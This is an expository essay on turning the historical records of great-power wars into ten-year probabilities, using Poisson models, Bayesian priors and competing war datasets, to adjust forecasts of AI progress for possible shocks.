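# Base rates of great-power war, pandemics and financial crises over ten-year windows

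## Turning a historical record into a ten-year probability

A base rate is the frequency of a kind of event in a historical record. Forecasters use it as a first estimate of the event's probability in a coming period, as insurers do with floods and house fires. Pandemics, global financial crises and wars between great powers (the states that a given dataset ranks among the strongest of their time) are much rarer, with only a handful of each on record, so estimating their probability takes more care. Two people can start from the same history and reach estimates that differ by a factor of two or three without either making an arithmetic mistake.

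The figures matter for forecasting artificial intelligence because people who extend a trend in computing power or research output usually assume that the peace, public health and available credit under which it arose will continue.

### What AI forecasters take for granted

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will build a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The dates from its two models explicitly assume that no pandemic, nuclear war or similar catastrophe happens, that nobody deliberately slows development, and that supply chains keep working. The paper also gives an overall forecast that allows for geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's median in that forecast was 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 from the two models, but the difference reflects every influence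 outside the models, not only shocks.

A later model from the same line of work, described in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), depends on growth in computing power, research labour and other inputs. The paper predicts that growth will slow if companies run up against limits on chips, investment, recruits or energy. That slowdown would be gradual, whereas a war or a credit crisis can stop growth within weeks. Lifland moved his median date for fully automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data.

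A base rate can be used to adjust a forecast that assumes no shock. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by some date if no shock happens. A serious shock has a 20% chance of happening before then, and would cut the milestone's chance of arriving on time to 20%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 20%, or 44%. The correction is only 6 percentage points in this example, but it grows with the probability of the shock and the harm it does.

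### The takeoff window and the size of shock that matters

The takeoff window is the period of five to fifteen years in which AI, if it does so at all, goes from speeding up research to transforming the economy. Definitions of takeoff differ. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, focuses on the period from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to human-level AI. The December 2025 update starts later, at fully automated coding, and ends at superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland gives a 30% chance that this second period lasts less than a year and a 60% chance that it lasts less than three. The choice of boundaries matters because a short takeoff leaves little time for anything to interrupt it. An event with a 1% yearly chance has about a 1% chance of occurring during a one-year takeoff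 and about a 14% chance of occurring during a fifteen-year window.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to measure how bad the interruption must be. It uses the "time horizon" defined by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In the paper's model, it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which improves as researchers spend compute on experiments. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates over those years, the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

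At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows almost elevenfold in two normal years. At half that growth rate, it grows a little more than threefold, which leaves progress one year behind schedule. If compute stopped growing for two years, the delay would be two years. A one-year delay is a fifth of a five-year window but is hard to notice in a fifteen-year one. A shock therefore starts to matter when it holds down the growth of compute, or the investment and research behind it, for a year or more. A fall in share prices would not meet that threshold if it left chip orders and construction unaffected.

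Longer slowdowns delay AI progress more. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, and find that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The calculation assumes only an ordinary slowdown in investment, with no war or financial crash.

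The proportional rule's authors acknowledge that it has a weak point, because they rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more computing power. Their experiments on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models fit the theory fairly well, but they do not consider them decisive. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect of adding AI researchers is disputed. In most simulations of the AI Futures model, most progress comes from software, but limited compute for experiments still holds back a company that has fully automated its coding. If software can advance without new chips, it would take a larger shock to cause the same delay.

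### Reference class, severity and exposure

Behind every base rate lie three choices, and a forecaster can change the answer substantially with any of them.

The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the one being forecast. For a war between the United States and China, it might be all wars between states, all wars with a great power on each side, or only the two world wars. A broad class includes more cases, but many are poor matches, and narrowing it to closer matches may leave almost none. Scholars also disagree about which states were great powers, so their counts of great-power wars differ.

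The ten-year probability depends on how severe an event must be to count. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, taken from the Correlates of War, a standard scholarly dataset. Each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and a new one began every 1.91 years on average. Only 24 of them, or about one every seven and a half years, had at least 26,625 battle deaths, and only two were world wars. Over the 181 years of the record, these counts imply that the chance of at least one new war in ten years is above 99% at the lowest threshold, about 73% at the middle one and about 10% for world wars. For AI forecasting, the threshold should follow from the yardstick above, but historians record deaths rather than lost years of chip production, so battle deaths have to stand in for disruption.

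Exposure is the time during which the event could have happened and somebody would have recorded it. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, a guide to a statistics program, gives the standard formula for the rate, the number of events divided by the time at risk. One mistake is to start the clock at an event. The two world wars in the roughly 210 years since the Napoleonic Wars give a chance of about 9% a decade. Counting from 1914 raises it to about 16%, only because the record then starts with a war.

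The other trap is misreading the units of a rate. Economists often count banking crises per country per year, so fifty countries observed for forty years count as 2,000 country-years. If each country had a 2% chance of a crisis each year, a given country would have an 18% chance of at least one over a decade. If crises struck countries independently, the chance that at least one of the fifty had a crisis in a single year would be 64%. Neither figure is the chance that many large economies have a crisis at the same time.

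### From a yearly rate to a window of years

The simplest way to turn a yearly rate into a ten-year probability is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from 100%. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of a year without an event is 99%. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one event.

Statisticians usually let the event strike at any moment instead of once a year. A Poisson process is a model of this kind, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one event is then

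P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

where exp(−x) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power −x. For a 1% rate over ten years, the product of rate and years is 0.1, exp(−0.1) is 0.905, and P is 9.5%.

| Yearly rate | Average gap between events | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 4.9% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 2% | 50 years | 9.5% | 18.1% | 25.9% |
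| 5% | 20 years | 22.1% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

For rare events, multiplying the annual rate by the number of years gives nearly the right probability. The estimate becomes too high as the product grows. A rate of 5% a year over 15 years gives 75%, but the true probability is 53%, because some 15-year periods would have two or three events and others none.

The formula can also convert a probability over many years into a yearly rate, which helps in comparing forecasts over different periods. A 20% chance over 25 years implies a yearly rate of about 0.9%, or about 8.5% over ten years. If a shock in the last three years of a ten-year takeoff would come too late to delay it much, only the first seven years count, and a 1% yearly rate gives a 6.8% chance of a shock in that time.

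### Two world wars in 210 years

Two world wars in 210 years make a rate of 0.95% a year, which the formula converts to a 9.1% probability over a decade. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 1% a year, we would expect 2.1 world wars in 210 years, and the chance of exactly two would be 27%. That chance would be 19% at a true rate of 0.5%, and 13% at 2%. All three rates are therefore plausible, though the highest is four times the lowest. A rate of 5% fits the record poorly, because it would produce exactly two wars in only about one of every 700 such periods.

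Bayesian statistics turns this comparison into an estimate. The analyst gives each possible rate a starting weight, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed events at that rate. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The rescaled weights, called the posterior, show how plausible each rate is.

The convenient prior for the rate of Poisson events is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two parameters. One parameter acts like a number of events and the other like a number of years, so the gamma-Poisson estimate updates the prior by adding the observed events to the first and the observed years to the second.

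An analyst with no earlier information commonly starts with the Jeffreys prior, which weights each possible rate by one over its square root. The answer then doesn't depend on whether the analyst thinks in events per year or years per event. The documentation of *poisson_test_b*, an R function, gives this prior as a gamma distribution with parameters 0.5 and 0, equivalent to half an event in zero years. Adding two wars in 210 years gives an average rate of 2.5 divided by 210, or 1.2% a year.

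Averaging the ten-year probability over all the plausible rates gives 1 − (210/220)^2.5, which is 11%. Most of the rise from 9% comes from the extra half-event in the exponent.

The middle 90% of the posterior covers yearly rates from 0.27% to 2.6%, or from one world war in about 370 years to one in 38. This gives a chance of roughly 3% to 23% over a decade. The exact limits that StatsDirect describes use no prior, and they give a similarly wide range for the same two wars, about 2% to 26%. Two events are too few to justify a figure as precise as 9.1% for the chance of a world war this decade, even if the nineteenth century is a fair guide to the twenty-first.

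### A long run with no events

Some of the shocks that worry forecasters have never happened, or have not happened since a date that seems to begin a new era. No world war has occurred in the 81 years since 1945, so the simple rate is zero, and the formula gives a third world war a probability of zero, which nobody should believe. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, a study of detectors that register no counts, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable solution to this problem in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods.

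A record with no events still puts an upper limit on the annual rate. The limit is the rate that would have produced at least one event with 95% probability, which is very nearly 3 divided by the number of years. For 81 years, it is 3.7% a year, or 31% a decade. Considered alone, 81 years without an event are therefore strong evidence only against decade risks above about 31%. Lowering the limit to 5% a decade would take nearly 600 years without an event.

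A best estimate needs a prior, and here the choice of prior starts to matter. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) compares the Jeffreys prior with one that weights each rate by one over the rate. If no events have occurred, the second prior fails because the resulting weights don't add up to a finite total, while the Jeffreys prior still gives a usable answer. Kerman, in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, warns that the usual priors distort estimates most when events are few, and proposes starting with a third of an event instead of half. A uniform prior, which weights all rates equally, is equivalent to starting with one event.

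| Prior | Two events in 210 years: chance per decade | No events in 81 years: chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (one event) | 13% | 11% |
| Jeffreys (half an event) | 11% | 6% |
| Kerman's (a third of an event) | 10% | 4% |
| One over the rate (no event) | 9% | no answer |

Different priors give estimates within a few percentage points of each other when the record contains two events, but when it contains none, the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest. That difference comes entirely from the analyst's starting weights. A 6% estimate based on no recorded events is better read as "probably under 10%, possibly 20%."

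The years since 1945 without a world war are some evidence that the risk has fallen. There were two world wars in the 130 years before the end of the Second World War, a rate of 1.5% a year. Had that rate continued, the chance of 81 years without another would have been 29%. Someone who began with even odds between "the old rate continues" and "the risk has fallen almost to zero" should now give the second view a probability of about 78%. That leaves more than a one-in-five chance that the old rate still applies and the long gap has been luck. Starting the record in 1945 also excludes both world wars, so the choice between the table's two columns depends on whether the periods before and after nuclear weapons belong in the same reference class.

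### Unsteady rates and extreme sizes

Every calculation so far treats the process as stationary, meaning that its rate and its distribution of sizes do not change over time. In Clauset's count of wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, one began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, every 2.7 years in the later part of that period, from 1914 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The formula turns these rates into ten-year probabilities of 80%, 98% and 54%. Clauset finds that both the violent spell and the quiet one are compatible with a process that never changed, since chance alone bunches events together. Using only the most recent period can therefore mean fitting the forecast to noise, but averaging over two centuries can hide a real change.

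Estimating the size of events is a separate difficulty. Human heights follow a bell curve, so a few hundred measurements are enough to estimate closely the height of the tallest person one is likely to meet. War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. Clauset illustrates the difference by imagining that Americans had the same average height, about 1.7 metres, but that their heights followed a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which frequency falls in proportion to a fixed power of size. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

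Most wars kill relatively few people and a few kill enormous numbers, so a single war can sharply raise an average that had looked low. The average death toll of past wars is therefore a poor guide to the next one, and a future war could be deadlier than any so far. The chance that a war's death toll will exceed a stated threshold can be estimated more reliably, because an enormous war adds only one to the count of wars above that threshold.

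## Two lists of great-power wars and why their rates differ

Forecasters can also choose which wars to count by who fights instead of by how many die. A great-power war has at least one great power on each side, and most counts of such wars draw on one of two lists. The first starts in 1495 and implies a 74% chance that a great-power war begins in any ten-year window. The second starts in 1816 and implies a 38% chance. The lists differ on several wars, but most of the gap between the two rates comes from their starting dates.

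The longer list comes from *War in the Modern Great Power System* (Levy, 1983). Jack Levy, a political scientist, went back five centuries because the standard data began in 1816 and included fewer than ten wars between great powers, too few for the statistical tests he wanted to run. His list, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, contains 119 wars from 1495 to 1975 that involved a great power, including 64 in which great powers fought each other.

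The shorter list comes from the Correlates of War project, which is also the source of Clauset's 95 wars. In *The Long Peace*, Siverson and Ward (2002) found ten wars in the project's data since 1816 that had "major powers", the project's term for great powers, on both sides.

### What counts as a great power, and what counts as a war

Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, defines great powers as states that have high military capability relative to others, can use force beyond their borders, play a large part in international security and are seen by other states as great powers. France and England are on his list throughout. The Ottoman Empire leaves in 1699, the Netherlands in 1713, Sweden in 1721 and Spain in 1808. Russia joins in 1721, Prussia in 1740, Italy in 1861, the United States in 1898, Japan in 1905 and China in 1949.

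The Correlates of War project has no such definition. Small and Singer, in *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*, describe their major powers only as "reflecting the historians' consensus". Their list resembles Levy's for the same years, but Japan joins in 1895 and China in 1950. Russia drops out during its civil war, and Germany for some years after each world war. Germany and Japan both return in 1991.

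Neither approach gives a test that an outsider could apply. Lind (2024) points out that scholars often debate the rise and fall of great powers without saying what threshold a state must cross to count as one. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix that compares four scholars' lists, finds that some of the usual criteria are circular, as when a great power is defined as a state that can fight a major war and a major war as one that great powers fight. Scholars also tend to judge a state's status by its behaviour, which they can do only after it has acted.

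The rules for what counts as a war are clearer. Levy requires an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. The Correlates of War project requires 1,000 within twelve months, in sustained combat between the armed forces of recognised states. Sarkees adds in *The COW Typology of War* that, to count as a participant, a state must have at least 1,000 troops in active combat or suffer at least 100 deaths.

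### Eleven wars since 1815

After 1815, Levy has nine great-power wars and the Correlates of War project has ten. They agree on eight.

| War | Levy | Correlates of War |
|---|---|---|
| Crimean War, 1853–56 | Yes | Yes |
| War of Italian Unification, 1859 | Yes | Yes |
| Austro-Prussian War, 1866 | Yes | Yes |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | Yes | Yes |
| Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | No | Yes |
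| First World War, 1914–18 | Yes | Yes |
| Russian Civil War, 1918–21 | Yes | No |
| Changkufeng War, 1938 | No | Yes |
| Nomonhan War, 1939 | Yes | Yes |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes |
| Korean War, 1950–53 | Yes | Yes |

Levy includes the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 among his 119 wars, but with Russia as the only great power, because Japan joined his list of great powers in 1905. So, oddly, the war in which Japan showed its strength by beating Russia doesn't count as a war between great powers.

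Levy includes the Russian Civil War because Britain, France, the United States and Japan sent troops to Russia, though he puts the great powers' own battle deaths at only about 5,000. The other list excludes the war for two separate reasons. Russia was not a major power in those years, and the project does not treat a civil war as a war between states merely because outsiders intervene.

Soviet and Japanese forces fought the Changkufeng and Nomonhan wars on the borders of Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Levy lists only Nomonhan, with 16,000 deaths, and later doubted even that one. Removing both from the Correlates of War list leaves eight wars and lowers the ten-year probability from 38% to 32%.

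The Korean War is on both lists, but it counts as a great-power war only if China was a great power when it fought the United States, Britain and France. Of the four lists of great powers in the appendix, one includes China from 1945, one from 1949 and one from 1950. The fourth, by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, never includes it. China was a borderline case because its government had won the civil war only a year before, although it went on to fight three established powers to a stalemate.

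Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, counts differently from his own dataset, giving three great-power wars in the twentieth century and "arguably none" since 1945. In a note, he explains that the total would be five if he included the Nomonhan War and treated China as a great power before the Korean War. The three must therefore be the two world wars and the Russian Civil War.

Removing the Korean War from the Correlates of War list leaves nine wars and a rate of 35% per decade, so it changes the long-run rate only slightly. It has a larger effect on how people describe the present. The current peace between great powers has lasted 73 years if it began when the Korean War ended in 1953, and 81 years if it began at the end of the Second World War.

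Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reproduces a third list, by Raimo Väyrynen, which changes little. It has nine major-power wars since 1825, including the Russo-Japanese War and the Russian Civil War but not the Italian war of 1859. Counting every war in the table above gives a ten-year probability of 41%. Dropping the five doubtful cases (the Russo-Japanese War, the Russian Civil War, the two border wars and Korea) leaves six wars and lowers the probability to 25%.

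### The five centuries behind the 74%

Those disputes cannot explain the 74% figure, which comes from the years before 1816. Levy's list has 55 great-power wars from 1495 to 1815, or one every six years, and nine since then. The sixteenth century had 26, the seventeenth 17 and the eighteenth ten. The nineteenth and twentieth had five each.

Some of the early total depends on how wars are counted. Fifteen of the wars were against the Ottoman Empire, which some historians treat as outside the European system. Levy also splits the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 into four wars but counts each world war once. Leaving out the Ottoman wars and merging the four phases reduces the list to 46 wars and the ten-year probability from 74% to 62%. That is still far above any estimate the modern record supports, so early modern great powers did fight each other more often.

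Many of those wars were small. Arundel's Rebellion of 1549–50, in which England fought France, killed about 6,000 soldiers from the great powers, while the Second World War killed almost 13 million. Levy notes that great-power wars became less frequent but more severe over five centuries. A forecaster who uses 74% as the chance of a modern great-power war is therefore assuming that wars as destructive as those of the twentieth century happen as often as the smaller wars of the sixteenth.

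Starting in 1816 creates its own downward bias in the rate, because the date falls just after the Napoleonic Wars, at the beginning of what Levy calls the most peaceful century of modern history. No great powers fought each other between 1815 and the Crimean War. A record starting in 1790 would include more than two decades of almost continuous war, though Levy's list counts that fighting as only two wars.

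### No qualifying war since Korea

The last four wars on Levy's list, in Hungary, Suez, the Himalayas and Vietnam, each had great powers on only one side. So did the larger wars since 1975 in which great powers fought, including those in Afghanistan, the Falklands, Kosovo and Iraq. Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969, but the clashes killed far fewer than 1,000 people. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) extends the project's lists to the end of 2024 and lists no new major powers.

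Russia's war in Ukraine easily passes the threshold for deaths, but Ukraine is not a great power. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have supplied it with weapons, money and intelligence. None of them has put 1,000 troops into combat or lost 100, so none counts as a participant. North Korea has sent soldiers to fight for Russia, but it is not on any list of great powers.

If this rule counted weapons deliveries as participation, Vietnam in the 1960s and Afghanistan in the 1980s would also be great-power wars, and the category would cover much of the Cold War. The rule can still seem like a technicality, because a power that arms one side may affect the outcome more than one that sends a brigade. The distinction is not perfectly clear even for soldiers, since neither list names the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, although Soviet pilots secretly flew against American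 ones there.

A better reason to keep indirect wars separate in AI forecasting is that they do less harm to the supply of computing power. The time horizon of AI agents kept doubling at its usual pace through the first three years of the war in Ukraine. A direct war between the United States and China would put chip factories, shipping and trade at risk at once. But neither list would include a blockade that stopped chip exports for a year and killed fewer than 1,000 people.

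### The probability for a decade under each definition

The table applies the Poisson formula to each definition of great-power war. The final column gives the middle 90% of plausible values under the Jeffreys prior. The main estimate for the years since 1953 also uses that prior, because those years had no such war.

| Definition and period | Wars | Years | Chance per decade | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
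| Levy's great-power wars, 1495–1975 | 64 | 481 | 74% | 66–80% |
| Correlates of War, 1816–2026 | 10 | 211 | 38% | 24–54% |
| Levy's great-power wars, 1816–2026 | 9 | 211 | 35% | 21–51% |
| Levy's "general wars", 1495–2026 | 10 | 532 | 17% | 10–26% |
| World wars only, 1816–2026 | 2 | 211 | 9% | 3–23% |
| Any great-power war since Korea, 1953–2026 | 0 | 73 | 6% | 0–23% |

Levy defines general wars as those that draw in nearly all the great powers. Goldstein reports that Levy found ten since 1495, including the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. That is almost twice the rate of world wars since 1816, and it is based on a much longer record.

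The ranges account for chance variation in the number of wars but not for error in the choice of definition. The first row has the narrowest range relative to its size but is probably the least useful, because its precision comes from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Extending Levy's full record to 2026 with no further wars lowers the estimate only from 74% to 70%.

The second row is a reasonable long-run figure for a direct clash of any size between great powers, but it is too high for a war that would delay AI by a year. Half of the ten wars in that row lasted less than eight months, including the Austro-Prussian War, which lasted about six weeks. A short war could still do lasting damage if it destroyed chip factories. For a war on the scale of 1914 or 1939, the 9% and 17% rows are more suitable.

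The last row gives the right rate only if the years before 1953 are no longer relevant, and that depends on how surprising it is to have had so many years without a great-power war since then.

### How surprising is the long peace?

Levy wrote in 1991 that, given the experience of the past five centuries, the probability of no war between the great powers in the 44 years from 1945 to 1989 was about 0.5%. The 64 wars in 481 years imply an average of 5.9 wars in 44 years, and the Poisson probability of none is then 0.3%, close to Levy's figure.

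The number is less striking than it looks because it depends on two choices. The first is to include the sixteenth century when calculating the rate. From 1816 to 1945, Levy's list has eight great-power wars in 130 years, and at that rate the chance of 44 years without one is about 7%. The second is to leave out the Korean War, which Levy's own dataset counts as a great-power war. If it is included, the 44 years contained one war, and the chance of at most one at the 1816–1945 rate is 25%.

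So by 1989 the evidence for a change was weak, but the peace has since lasted another 37 years. If the ten wars on the Correlates of War list had begun at random times over 211 years, there would be a 1.4% chance that none began in the last 73. There would be about a 16% chance of a gap at least that long somewhere in the record, and historians would have remarked on it wherever it fell. But a forecaster is concerned with the present gap, so the 1.4% figure is more relevant.

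The calculation also assumes the wars were independent, which they were not. The two border wars and the Second World War all began within about fourteen months. Treating those three as one outbreak raises the 1.4% to about 3%. This is suggestive evidence of a lower rate, but formal tests for a decline in war have to use more than one gap.

### Counting by pairs of states

Siverson and Ward argue that people who call the long peace exceptional have studied wars and neglected periods of peace. They instead take every pair of major powers and measure how long each pair went without fighting. Their standard for comparison is the 42 years from the Berlin crisis of 1947 to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

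Britain and the United States, for example, were both major powers from 1898 to 2000 and never fought. Those 103 years contain 62 overlapping periods of 42 years, the first starting in 1898 and the last in 1959. Across all pairs, Siverson and Ward count 2,660 years of peace and 881 such periods. They divide the periods by the years and conclude that about a third of the major powers' experience of peace consists of 42-year periods, so that a peace of this length "is not especially rare".

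Two entries in the table are wrong. One gives Britain and Japan 40 periods in a stretch of only ten years, which is too short to contain any. The other records unbroken peace between France and Russia from 1816 to 1918, although the two fought in the Crimean War. Correcting both reduces the total to 800 periods and the share from 33% to 30%, but the argument still holds.

A more serious problem is that this share is not a probability. Britain and the United States stayed at peace with each other the entire time, yet their share is only 60%, because no 42-year period can start in the last 41 years of the record. The share therefore depends heavily on how long two states stayed on the list. Because the periods overlap, the 881 periods come from only about 35 separate stretches of peace.

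It also concerns peace between only one pair of states for 42 years, a much weaker condition than Levy's, which is peace between all of them. If each of ten pairs independently had a one-in-three chance of staying at peace that long, the chance that all ten would do so is about one in 59,000. Real pairs are not independent, because alliances pull several states into the same war or keep them all out of it, so the true chance is far higher, though still below one in three.

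Siverson and Ward make a better argument in the same paper. More great powers means more pairs that could fight, so a fair comparison should account for the number of pairs. From 1871 to 1913, there were about 20 pairs in an average year and one war between major powers, the Russo-Japanese War. From 1947 to 2000, there were about 12 pairs and also one war, in Korea. War was therefore rarer relative to the number of pairs in the earlier period, which makes that peace more remarkable.

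Siverson and Ward's figures support their view that, as of 2000, the small number of great-power wars since 1947 was not unusual. A pair-year is one pair of great powers for one year. The period from 1816 to 1913 had 1,476 pair-years and five wars, or one war per 295 pair-years. The period from 1947 to 2000 had 638 pair-years, after correcting a small multiplication error in the paper. At the earlier rate, it would have had about two wars, with a 36% chance of one or none. It had one. However, this comparison omits the years from 1914 to 1946, and including both world wars in the earlier rate would make the later peace look more unusual.

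The same data give a rough rate of war for a particular pair of major powers, such as the United States and China. Seven pairs went to war between 1816 and 1913, and three fought in Korea. Ten in 2,114 pair-years is about 0.5% a year, or 5% a decade. This rate is too low as an average because it omits the world wars, and it doesn't account for whether the two states are rivals.

When extended to 2026, Siverson and Ward's method gives some support to the view they set out to refute, that the peace has been unusual. Germany and Japan returned to the list in 1991, which raised the number of pairs from ten to 21, and no pair has fought since. The rate for 1816–1913 now predicts four wars since 1947, and the chance of one or none has fallen from 36% to 9%. The support is limited because ten of the 21 pairs are drawn from the United States and four of its allies, and adding pairs of friendly states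 inflates the number of wars the method predicts.

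## Is the risk of a very large war constant? Clauset's model and its critics

The gap since the Korean War is only one observation, so statisticians have studied the timing and size of every recorded war, including small ones. They disagree about the findings, but both sides build on the work of the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson.

Richardson claimed that the wars of 1820 to 1945 began at random at a constant average rate, as in a Poisson process, and that their sizes followed a power law. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) gives his exponent for wars as about 1.5. The exponent sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, so a lower exponent means that a larger share of wars are huge. Neither the rate nor the exponent changes over time in this model, so if both claims are right, the risk of a huge war is the same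 today as it was in 1820. Richardson suspected that the ups and downs in his record "might be merely random".

### Clauset's test

Clauset checked both claims against the 95 wars between states in his data, which covered almost 60 more years than Richardson's. The gaps between wars varied about as much as they would in a Poisson process. A power law with an exponent of 1.53 fitted the 51 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. Smaller wars followed a slightly different curve.

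Under this law, the chance that one of the 51 larger wars kills at least x soldiers is

P = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 30% as common. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths in this dataset, or 2,356 times the threshold. The formula gives a war that reaches the threshold a 1.6% chance of growing that large. Since 51 of the 95 wars reached the threshold, the chance for any new war is about 0.9%. A new war starts every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 times a century, so the chance of at least one on that scale in a century is about 37%. Clauset averages over many versions of the model, each fitted to resampled data, and gets 43%.

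That is 5% to 6% a decade. The simple count of two world wars in 210 years gave 9%, but only one of them reached the size Clauset asks about.

He then used simulated histories to judge how unusual the years since 1940 have been. Each simulation kept the real starting dates of the wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 on record, so the risk of a war being large never changed. Large wars are again those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, about a quarter of all the wars, and only five began in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

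Clauset also calculated that if large wars kept arriving at the post-1940 rate, it would take about another century for the record to be too peaceful to fit the constant-risk model, by the usual 5% standard. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has ruled out that scenario. He concludes that any change in the risk after 1945 cannot have been dramatic, though he does not claim to have proved that the risk is constant.

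The 62% supports the constant-risk view less than it seems to, because it is the chance of such a peaceful stretch occurring anywhere in 181 years, and a forecaster cares about the most recent stretch. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, count 38 wars between states since 1946 in the same dataset, five of them large. If each war had a one-in-four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6% of the time. The share of wars that were large fell from one in three before 1946 to about one in eight since then.

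This comparison has its own bias, because people chose 1945 as the dividing line knowing that the deadliest war on record ended that year. Even so, Clauset's data contain more evidence of a change than his headline figure suggests.

### Searching for the date of a change

Researchers can avoid that bias by using a statistical method to pick the date. Several teams have searched the record of battle deaths for a change point, a date at which the behaviour of a series shifts.

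Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed 95 wars from the same dataset as Clauset and found that war sizes did change, most likely in 1950. They modelled the full range of sizes instead of only the extreme tail, which partly explains why their result is the opposite of Clauset's. There are dozens of wars from which to detect a fall in typical size, but only two world wars from which to detect a fall in the chance of another.

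The date of the change to a more peaceful era is uncertain. Cunen first put the clearest change in 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo article *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, still treat 1939 and 1965 as likely alternatives to 1950. A change in 1965 would place the Korean War in the more violent era and make the peaceful era only about 60 years long.

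Cunen and Hjort tried to narrow the range using how often the word "anti-war" appears in Google's collection of digitised books. The word counts alone give 1962, and combining them with the battle deaths gives 1965. Combining them is valid only if attitudes to war and the size of wars changed at the same time. They left out the word counts before 1914 because the word was hardly used until then and its first rise would have dominated the result. They present the exercise as an illustration of a method, and it adds little to the case for any particular year.

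Fagan and colleagues looked for breaks in a wider set of wars, including civil and colonial ones. Their algorithm divides the record into segments, balancing fit to the data against a penalty for each extra break. They trust a date most when two versions with different penalties agree on it. For the Correlates of War data, both versions put one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second.

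Those dates leave three periods, with an exceptionally violent one in the middle. They support the claim that war became less deadly after 1945, but only compared with the three decades before. They do not establish whether the world has been safer since 1945 than it was between 1823 and 1913. The two versions did not agree on any date when applied to the raw death counts in a second dataset, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, although simulations suggested that some change had occurred.

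### Deaths per war or deaths per person

The case for a decline looks much stronger if each war's deaths are divided by the world's population at the time. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) makes this adjustment for the 574 civil and interstate wars in Gleditsch's data. It then tests whether the share of wars above a given size before the end of 1945 predicts the share afterwards, as it should if nothing changed.

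There were 362 wars in the earlier period, and only the Second World War killed as many as 781 people per 100,000. If each of the 212 later wars had a 1 in 362 chance of matching it, the chance that none did was 56%. Two of the earlier wars killed at least 499 per 100,000, the First World War's level, and the chance of no later war that size was 31%. For wars at least as deadly as the American Civil War, which killed 52 per 100,000, the chance was 17%. None of these probabilities is low enough to rule out a constant risk.

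Spagat and van Weezel then moved the dividing line to 1950, which put two of the eight largest wars relative to population, the second phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, in the earlier period. With this split, they could reject constant risk at the 5% level for a wide range of war sizes. The change-point studies give some independent support for 1950, but the result is fragile because it depends on which period those two wars fall in.

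It also depends on dividing deaths by population, as Spagat and van Weezel acknowledge. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) analysed almost the same wars using both raw deaths and deaths per head, estimating for each possible date the probability that wars were smaller afterwards. Averaged over all sizes of war, that probability never rose above 37% with raw deaths. With deaths per head, it passed 66% in 1940 and stayed above that level, and the most likely date of change was 1947.

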